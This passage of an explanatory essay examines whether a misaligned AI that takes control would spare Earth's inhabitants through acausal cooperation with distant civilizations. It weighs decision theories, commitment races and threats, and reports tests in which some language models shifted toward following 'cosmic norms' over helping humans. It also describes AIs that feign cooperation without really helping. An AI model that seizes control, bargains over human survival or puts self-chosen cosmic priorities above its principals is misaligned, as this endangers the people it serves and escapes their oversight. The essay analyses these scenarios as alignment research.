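A commenter on Redwood Research's estimates was much more doubtful. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would spare humans for the sake of trade with aliens, with or without contact, at 5–10%. The aliens' kindness would have to be so specific to humanity that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for their regret at its absence.

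### What else the same star could buy

That doubt leads to the main objection to the argument, which is that giving up little by sparing a living world isn't enough reason to spare it. A star is a tiny share of a galaxy, but an AI can make as much from it as from any similar star. If the AI's partners would value flourishing minds or some other good more than the living world, it should use the star for that instead. The same applies to every other star with a living world.

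Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whose earlier arguments Matolcsi was answering, similarly argued in the discussion of the proposal that anyone who wants to save humans has to outbid other agents who want the same planet. For example, an AI elsewhere might offer two planets' worth of paperclips for one planet's worth of staples. Civilizations that care about humans might also prefer to recreate them in their own territory, to avoid the difficulty of compensating a distant AI. Another participant wasn't sure he would use any resources to save the original Earth if he could build a new one more easily.

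Soares later conceded part of the argument. He had thought rescuers would struggle to work out which doomed civilizations really existed, but came to accept that they could get around this. He also accepted that a "not vanishingly small" share of aliens might help because of a mutual arrangement. But he still thought any rescue could easily depend on the whims of aliens who happened to like us.

Partners in an acausal compromise don't make bids, but their values compete in the same way. In the common example, a consensus good that all 1,000 civilizations value at 0.01 is worth 10 to the compromise for each unit of resources. Suppose 20% of the civilizations value a spared world at v for each unit that the AI leaves unused. Sparing it is then worth 200v, so it beats the consensus good only if

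200v > 10

or v is greater than 0.05. These 200 civilizations have to value the spared world five times as much as the consensus good, because only a fifth of the partners share their concern. If there were no consensus good, the AI would compare 200v with the 1 unit of value it could get from its own goods, and v would need to be only 0.005.

The other 800 civilizations lose a little whenever an AI spares a world, because they would have preferred that it use those resources for the consensus good. If living worlds and their stars take up a millionth of each region, the 800 lose only about a millionth of that good. The 200 could compensate them with an equally small favour, such as setting aside a little of their own territory for something only the 800 want.

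Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one amounts to a v of 10. At that value, one civilization in the thousand would match the consensus good, and two would exceed it. But Matolcsi says he makes the offer because part of him doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He accepts that it is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who could fill ten planets with happy people instead of saving one.

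The value per unit also depends on how much the AI sets aside. Suppose that v is exactly 0.05 when the AI spares a planet and its star, and that the 200 civilizations care only whether the planet survives. If the AI also left a buffer of 15,000 stars, the same benefit would take 15,000 times the resources, and v would fall to about 0.000003. If it used the star and spared only the planet, v would rise to more than 16,000. The objection is strong against wide buffers and may well rule out leaving whole star systems unused, but it is much weaker against sparing only the planets. Partners who want untouched nature are harder to satisfy, because they may see little value in a planet surrounded by machinery.

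Many partners who like life would still prefer the AI to take the planet apart, because they want as much life as possible. Earth's oceans, air and living things make up only about a four-thousandth of its mass. The rest is rock and metal far below anything alive, which an AI could use to build habitats with much more living space than the planet's surface. The case for sparing the planet therefore depends on partners who care about the life already there.

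This favours young civilizations over other living worlds. Their members have wishes of their own, and creating new people elsewhere doesn't help the ones the AI kills. The norm of respecting boundaries also applies to them, since they can refuse consent. Animals without advanced intelligence can't negotiate, but some partners may object to killing them for similar reasons. Agents who value a world of microbes probably care about its natural origin or what might evolve there, and there may be fewer of them.

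A lifeless planet has no inhabitants to wrong. If partners want life there, the AI can introduce it instead of waiting. If they want life that starts by itself, they also have to account for the chance that it won't. Suppose life has a 1% chance of appearing, and the 200 civilizations value the planet only if it does. They would then have to value success at 5 per unit, instead of 0.05, for sparing the planet and its star to be worthwhile. Sparing both probably wouldn't be worthwhile in most cases, although an AI could still use the stars and leave the planets for last.

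An AI would also have to act on something it barely cares about. Redwood Research thinks it about 85% likely that a misaligned AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because it cared a little about them or because others would reward it. But Redwood also sees roughly a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, be racing other AIs, or never get around to something so minor. People and organizations rarely act on aims that matter this little to them, although an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better. The delay and the race matter mainly for the AI's home planet. Sparing a planet that its probes reach later wouldn't delay its first launches, but the AI would still have to remember to do it.

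### Suffering in the wild

Some partners might want the AI not to spare a living world. Many animals have far more young than can survive, and most of them soon die of hunger, disease or predation. People who conclude that wild nature contains more suffering than happiness may want to end or transform a biosphere. If evolution works similarly elsewhere, they would have the same objection to many other living planets.

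In the common example, suppose a further 5% of civilizations dislike a spared world by 0.1 per unit. These 50 civilizations reduce its value to the compromise by 5, so it beats the consensus good only if

200v − 5 > 10

which requires v to be above 0.075 instead of 0.05. If 20% object equally strongly, v has to exceed 0.15.

The objectors could well outnumber the supporters, since aversion to suffering may be one of the most widely shared concerns. But not all agents who want less suffering think nature contains more suffering than happiness, and some may think wild animals have a right to be left alone. An AI that had studied only one biosphere might not know how alien animals feel, or whether they feel anything.

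The conflict doesn't arise everywhere. For most of Earth's history, life consisted only of microbes, which probably can't suffer. Many living worlds may be at that stage. An objector might accept an AI that preserved these worlds and stepped in if animals began to evolve, although this would disappoint partners who wanted to see what evolution produced. The benefits of sparing a lifeless planet, and any suffering that resulted, would be even more remote.

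Members of young civilizations also suffer, but they may want to go on living and solve their own problems. A partner who would gladly end a wild ecosystem might refuse to kill people who would object. But if the civilization's planet also has many wild animals, sparing the people doesn't settle what to do about the animals.

### Moving, recording and assisting life

An AI that wanted a planet's material could move the planet's inhabitants. Redwood Research considers a case where an AI keeps humans alive in a shelter while it boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere. This would satisfy a partner who cared only about the civilization's survival, but not one who cared about its freedom or the ecosystem. An AI could instead move whole ecosystems into artificial habitats. It would gain little, because the planet contains such a small share of its star system's matter, and it might easily damage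 what it was trying to preserve.

Recording life would take even fewer resources. Redwood Research estimates that preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of an AI's resources, while keeping humans alive only as uploads, or digital copies of their minds, might use a trillionth. Redwood counts uploading people as killing them if they would, on reflection, reject being uploaded.

Matolcsi would give ten planets in exchange for leaving people physically alive, but only two for uploads whose experiences resembled those of living people. The eight extra planets are more than an AI would usually gain by using Earth for something else, so by his values fully sparing Earth is better, even though recording people takes fewer resources. The ratio may be quite different for microbes, because a stored genome and a detailed record of the environment might preserve most of what a partner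 cares about.

An AI could also postpone part of the decision by keeping records. Soares thinks it could keep copies of its makers' minds and sell them to aliens who would revive them. That would be ordinary trade on contact, so it wouldn't depend on ECL. An AI that found living worlds across many galaxies could likewise keep records of them in case a neighbour turned out to value them.

An AI could bring nature's defenders and critics closer together by helping living things, for example by treating diseases, preventing mass starvation or limiting how many young are born only to die. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving humans alone and ten more for improvements that he approved of and Earth's inhabitants didn't really oppose, such as ending animal suffering by some method that doesn't bother humans too much.

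Suppose 200 civilizations value an untouched biosphere at 0.1 per unit, and another 200 dislike it equally strongly. The two sides cancel out, so the AI should use the planet for the consensus good, which is worth 10 per unit. If the AI could remove most of the suffering, the supporters might value the altered biosphere at 0.08 and the critics might no longer object. The biosphere would then be worth 16 per unit, more than the consensus good. With only 50 critics, the untouched biosphere would already be worth 15, and reducing the suffering would raise that only to 16.

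The older AI in Alexander's story would reject all of this, because it wants no outside influence on any species that might create an AI. Some real partners might agree, particularly about young civilizations. But complete isolation would mean letting a civilization destroy itself. Matolcsi instead proposes that the AI stop humans from wiping themselves out or building another dangerous AI, and otherwise leave them alone.

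If an AI can't tell which of these courses its partners would prefer, it has a reason to leave living planets intact for now. It can dismantle or alter a planet later, but it can't restore a living world that it destroyed without first making a complete record.

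## Whether an AI would reason this way and keep to it

An AI will spare planets or make consensus goods for distant partners only if it regards its own choice as evidence about theirs. It also has to keep reasoning this way for billions of years, while it learns about its region and neighbours and perhaps redesigns how it makes decisions.

### Causal, evidential and updateless agents

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the choice can't change the contents and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because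 agents who do that nearly always find $1 million in it.

An AI that follows causal decision theory treats the decisions of the other 999 civilizations in the common example like the contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem, as something its own choice can't change. It therefore spends everything on its own goods, however similar the other civilizations' reasoning is to its own.

But even a causal agent may have reason to start cooperating. Oesterheld imagines a player who learns that exact copies of her will be made tonight and that she will play the donation game against them tomorrow. If she does nothing, everyone will defect and get $5,000. But if she hypnotizes herself into cooperating before she is copied, all the copies will cooperate too, and each will get $38,000. A causal AI could similarly adopt a policy of cooperating with any copies made of it later. This policy gives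 it no reason to help civilizations beyond the horizon, which are not copies of it. Oesterheld thinks the policy would support a weaker form of ECL if the many-worlds interpretation is correct.

Critics often object that evidential decision theory treats any correlation as a reason to act. In a problem devised by Yudkowsky, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. A gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to develop abscesses, but the gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone should therefore chew gum, but an agent who wanted good news about her genes would refuse it. If ECL depended on the same mistake, an AI should reject it.

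Oesterheld replies that the gene correlates with people's choices because it influences them, whereas similar agents reach the same conclusion because they reason in the same way. Several decision theories recommend both cooperating with similar reasoners and chewing gum. Even an evidential agent may chew it. The gene presumably works by giving people a craving, so someone who decides by thinking about the study learns almost nothing about her genes from her decision. By the same logic, an AI that compromises because of the argument for ECL learns nothing from that choice about agents who reject the argument or have never considered it.

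An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned the facts of its situation. It still uses new information. For example, it throws away an apple that tastes foul, because it would have planned to throw away any foul apple. It behaves differently from an evidential agent only in unusual cases, such as the donation game in which a postal worker tells every player what the others will do.

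| Situation | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game against near copies | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The same game after the postal worker's news | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Compromise with civilizations beyond the horizon | Refuses | Joins if the correlation is strong enough given everything it knows | Joins if the correlation was strong enough before it learned its position |

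An AI that is unsure which decision theory is right might still compromise, because its choice matters far more if it is evidence about what many others will choose. Philosophers call this argument the evidentialist's wager. Suppose the AI in the common example gives evidential decision theory a probability of 10% and causal decision theory 90%. With perfect correlation, a unit spent on a consensus good worth 0.01 yields 10 if the evidential view is right and 0.01 if the causal view is right. The expected value is about 1.01, slightly more than the 1 it would get from its own goods. With a million civilizations, a 0.01% probability for evidential decision theory would be enough. An AI might reasonably distrust an argument in which the size of the universe can outweigh almost any doubt about evidential decision theory. It might also deny that it can compare value across the two theories in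 this way.

### Evidence about agents with other values

An evidential AI gains from compromise only if its choice is evidence about agents whose values differ from its own. Finnveden considers this problem for two groups of people who want to improve the long-term future, one mainly by creating good things and the other mainly by preventing suffering. If a member of the first group helps the second, her choice could be evidence that distant people who share her values will do the same, which doesn't benefit those values. It could also be evidence that distant people who want to prevent suffering will help her group, which would benefit her values.

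The argument for ECL is almost the same whichever group she belongs to. This suggests that her decision is about equally good evidence about both groups, in which case she should be about as willing to help the other group as her own. But she has already seen some of how people in general respond to such arguments, so her own choice may be evidence mainly about people who are especially like her and in especially similar situations. Sharing her values may be an important part of being like her.

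Finnveden is quite uncertain, but he guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his own. He therefore concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about those different values as about his own. For an AI in the common example, a relative correlation of 10% would be just enough to justify a consensus good worth 0.01.

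Oesterheld is more optimistic because decision theories are about how to achieve goals, not which goals to have. Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, for instance, both reject causal decision theory but have very different values. Some moral realists might object that all sufficiently rational agents will discover the same moral truths, which would leave nobody with different values to cooperate with. Oesterheld answers that an agent with immoral goals can still pursue them rationally. He accepts that values and ways of making decisions may be linked in practice, but doubts the link is strong enough to make ECL much less important.

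Agents with different values can use the same decision theory and still make different choices. Two AIs that use evidential decision theory might disagree about how common civilizations are, which goods others want, or how strongly their own choices correlate with those of others. Any of these disagreements could lead one to compromise and the other to refuse. If an AI's training shapes its values and its reasoning together, the AIs most likely to share its view on these questions may also share its goals.

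Some proponents hope to avoid this problem by having each AI make a more abstract choice: whether to commit itself to promoting the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment. AIs with different values would face that choice in nearly the same form, even if their regions contained different opportunities. But they would still have to agree on who counts as a partner and how much weight each partner's values get, and their interests differ on both questions.

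An AI also cannot choose a commitment that favours itself and expect others to adopt it. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy in the donation game is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. The other players have no reason to give Dennis special treatment. If they reason as he does, a player called Dana will decide that everyone except Dana should cooperate.

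Low correlation with each individual agent is not necessarily a problem in a large universe. Oesterheld thinks cooperation could be worthwhile even if 99.99% of agents were not correlated with us at all. He also denies that this is a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous reward, because if many agents each have a small, independent chance of following an AI's choice, some of them almost certainly will. It would be such a bet if there were a small chance that they all followed and a large chance that none did. However many agents there are, the AI still has to weigh its correlation with those who share its values against its correlation with those who don't.

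Some agents might also do the opposite of what the AI does. Oesterheld supposes that you expect 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL to cooperate, and then learn that one of them, chosen at random, does. You would probably raise your estimate. Negative correlation is also limited mathematically. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of agents in a group of n can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is about −0.00025 for 1,000 civilizations. The lower limit makes large negative effects unlikely unless the AI is very unusual, but it doesn't show that the average is above zero.

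An AI might try to exploit the others by redesigning itself to do the opposite of what they do. It would then have to cooperate whenever they defected, and it has no way to find out what they are doing. If its choices were already correlated with theirs, deciding to redesign itself would also be evidence that they were redesigning themselves too.

### Losing influence by learning

Finnveden points out that an evidential agent can influence only things it hasn't yet learned about. This is a problem for an AI that has settled billions of galaxies. It still has no reports from beyond its horizon, but it may have met dozens of civilizations, found the remains of others and simulated the evolution of many more. It could learn from these how often civilizations compromise, and its own choice would then provide little further evidence about this.

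Suppose an AI initially considers all values equally likely for the share of civilizations that compromise, and treats its own decision as one more sample. If it compromises, it will expect 2/3 of the others to do so, and if it refuses, 1/3. Its choice changes its estimate by 33 percentage points. After it has seen n other civilizations decide, its choice changes the estimate by only 1/(n + 3).

In the common example, an AI that has seen no other civilizations' decisions expects a return of about 3.3 from a consensus good worth 0.01. After seeing seven decisions, it expects almost exactly 1. After eight, it expects only 0.91 and should keep its resources, whether those eight civilizations compromised or refused. The expected return would fall more slowly if the AI thought its reasoning resembled that of unseen civilizations more closely than its neighbours' reasoning did.

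Knowing how powerful it is could have a similar effect on an AI. Oesterheld describes a universe in which civilizations hide their strength, so none knows which is strongest. A leader whose civilization finds a much weaker one has reason to spare it, because a stronger civilization elsewhere may be making the same decision about hers. If every civilization displayed its strength, the strongest would realize that it had nothing to fear and might stop being friendly. An expansionist AI with billions of galaxies would know that it wasn't weak, even if it didn't know whether it was the strongest.

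Updatelessness is meant to solve this problem. In a thought experiment known as counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays even after learning that the coin landed tails, when paying can only lose it money.

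Oesterheld makes the same point about compromise with his cake machine, which lets each of two agents keep one cake or send 20% more cake to the other. The table shows what each agent gets under each policy if a cake of its favourite flavour is worth 2 and any other cake is worth 1.

| Policy | Agent whose favourite flavour the machine makes | Other agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own cake | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
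| They choose weights after learning the flavour | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| They commit to equal weights beforehand | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Before they know the flavour, both agents should prefer the last policy. Once they know it, the agent who ends up with nothing will wish it had kept its cake. An AI could be in that agent's position if its region turned out to have little of what it wanted but to be ideal for its partners' values. To get the full gains from the compromise, it would have to keep helping its partners anyway.

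An agent can justify compromise by committing to it before learning the relevant facts. But an AI may already know a lot when it first considers the question, including its own values and roughly how rich its region is. Some decision theorists think it should still follow the policy it would have chosen without that knowledge. Oesterheld notes that the arguments for this are more complicated and less well established than the argument from commitment. It is also unclear how much the AI should pretend not to know. If it ignores only the size of its region, it will still favour its own values, but if it ignores its values too, it has no reason to favour them.

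Committing early is also risky, because an AI knows least about decision theory and other civilizations at the start. It might bind itself to a mistaken theory or give too much weight to values that turn out to be rare. Finnveden warns that people might make unwise commitments if they think they are in a commitment race, in which each party hurries to bind itself before the others. For example, two AIs might each commit to fighting for a galaxy, expecting the other to back down. He suggests it could be safer to keep early AI systems away from such questions until they and people can handle them better.

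But an AI that waits too long may learn something that removes its reason to cooperate. It could reduce both risks by committing only to a general rule and working out the details later. The rule might be to do whatever it would have committed to in its original state of knowledge if it had thought carefully enough. Committing to a rule is safer than fixing the weights immediately, but the AI still has to choose the right rule and judge honestly what it would have wanted.

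### Which AIs would drop out

Some AIs would refuse to compromise even if they were evidential or updateless. An AI that cares only about its own region gains nothing from what happens elsewhere, although it may expand just as fast as any other. An AI that cares about only some distant places can still take part. Oesterheld gives the example of Luca, who values conscious experience and thinks that universes a computer could simulate contain none. The inhabitants of those universes can do nothing there that Luca values. He still has reason to help them if they care about what happens in his universe, because his helping them is evidence that other agents will help his values in places he cares about.

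AIs with no interest in consequences would also stay out of a compromise. Few people are like this. In the survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley to save five people even though this would kill one, and only 7.6% would not, although far fewer than half called themselves consequentialists. But developers could build an AI that cared only about following instructions or never breaking certain rules. It would join a compromise only if its instructions told it to, so its developers would be making the decision.

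Other AIs might care about distant consequences but refuse to serve values they find repugnant. Such an AI could decline to build torture chambers and still take part in the compromise by making consensus goods. But if it refuses to help any values it dislikes, its refusal is evidence that others are refusing to help its own. An AI might also accept the compromise in principle but do little to carry it out. Oesterheld warns against "compartmentalized good will", or talking at length about cooperation without really trying to achieve other agents' goals. Under ECL, an agent gains only if it really helps, whereas in ordinary cooperation it can also benefit from appearing helpful.

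The compromise could still be worthwhile if many civilizations dropped out. If an AI's choice changes each remaining partner's probability of cooperating by 33 percentage points, a consensus good worth 0.01 is worthwhile as long as about 300 of the 1,000 civilizations take part.

### Threats

Caring about distant events also gives others something to threaten. An AI that wants to prevent suffering everywhere might change its behaviour if it thought a distant agent would otherwise create a lot of it. Civilizations beyond its horizon couldn't threaten an AI that cares only about its own region. The danger is greatest for agents that mainly want to prevent bad outcomes, since others may be able to create those outcomes using few resources.

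A distant agent can't communicate its threat, so the threat can work only if the AI predicts it and gives in. The AI could adopt a policy of ignoring such threats, which would leave others with no reason to make them. Participants in ECL also have a reason not to threaten anyone, because making threats would be evidence that others were threatening them. But that doesn't restrain agents outside the compromise. An AI that models distant minds in detail to learn what they want may also discover what they are threatening to do.

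### Tests on language models

In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some have correct answers and test whether a model understands decision theory. One asks whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when a predictor is about to offer her two transparent boxes. Other questions ask about attitudes, such as whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy that can't see its choice. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that models that were better at decision theory, and more capable in general, were more likely to take only one box.

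In that post's informal tests, models from early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in a problem like the one about chewing gum. This combination fits theories that recommend cooperating with similar reasoners but ignoring correlations due to genes. Newer models seem to have similar views. When *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* compared models' preferences, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 answers it gave.

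The questions have since become a benchmark called DTBench, which Epoch AI says has 407 questions about capability and 130 about attitudes. Anthropic includes the capability questions in an index of reasoning about topics where answers can't practically be verified. A high score on the capability questions shows that a model can work out what each theory recommends, but it doesn't show that the model would follow any of them.

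*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 post, describes a more direct test of how models respond to the idea of cosmic norms. Its author started with 37 principles modelled on an early version of Anthropic's constitution for its AI. Six simulated delegates with different philosophies, including Kantian ethics, consequentialism and acausal coordination, proposed amendments. The author then had a model combine these into constitutions that put the probability that a cosmic host exists at either 10% or 90%.

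Each model tested read a constitution and responded to 30 dilemmas, which language models had written using ideas from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. The tested model had to choose between helping humans, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. Most tests had three runs. The project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists 106 further runs with 81 of the 2024 attitude questions. The table shows how the 90% constitution changed three models' answers.

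| Model | Change in choices that favour cosmic norms | Shift toward evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | From 18% to 35% | 29 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Up 4 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| GPT-5.1 | Down | 6 percentage points |

Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 points toward cosmic norms, about three answers out of 90. Gemini 3 Pro moved 25 points when it read a different constitution, which recommended choosing policies that would work well if many agents followed them but didn't mention aliens or simulations. This suggests that it was responding to the decision theory and not just to mentions of the cosmos. However, that constitution also left out an instruction to put preventing severe suffering first. This instruction led several models to reject the cosmic option in one dilemma, so its absence may explain part of the difference.

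These tests are small, and a model that follows unfamiliar norms in a story might not give galaxies to other civilizations. Language models also wrote the dilemmas and most of the constitutions, so the results may partly reflect how models respond to one another's fiction. It is unclear whether the models were reasoning about the arguments or matching patterns in the text. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes misread the basic premise. In two group discussions, it insisted that the 10% constitution gave the cosmic host a probability of 90%, although the other models quoted the text to correct it.

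Training can also change a model's attitudes quickly. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt, scored each one against the other 15, and reinforced those that did better than the group's average.

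Suppose eight of the answers cooperate and eight defect. A cooperating answer faces seven cooperators and eight defectors and scores −0.07 on average, while a defecting answer averages 1.07. The training therefore favours defection, even though every answer would score 1 if they all cooperated. The training evaluates each answer with the others held fixed, as causal decision theory does.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two switched the other way. The researchers deliberately used a very simple setting and don't know how strong the effect would be in ordinary training or how easily developers could counteract it. But if competition between AIs has a similar effect on other planets,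 the AIs that end up controlling galaxies may be less inclined to compromise than their makers.

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer as much as training does. After training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 attempts that cooperating with a copy is irrational, compared with none before. When asked instead whether LessWrong, whose members generally favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no all 20 times. A model that can give both answers doesn't have a settled view from which we could predict how it would use a galaxy. A future AI would also have much more time to think, and compromising would mean giving up real resources.

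Most of these questions concern predictors or exact copies, so they reveal little about whether a model's choice is evidence about agents with other values. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies whether signs of similarity lead models to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is the share of Newcomb-like questions that two models answer identically. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time. Even a much higher figure would show only how similar two AIs from Earth are, both trained on human writing.
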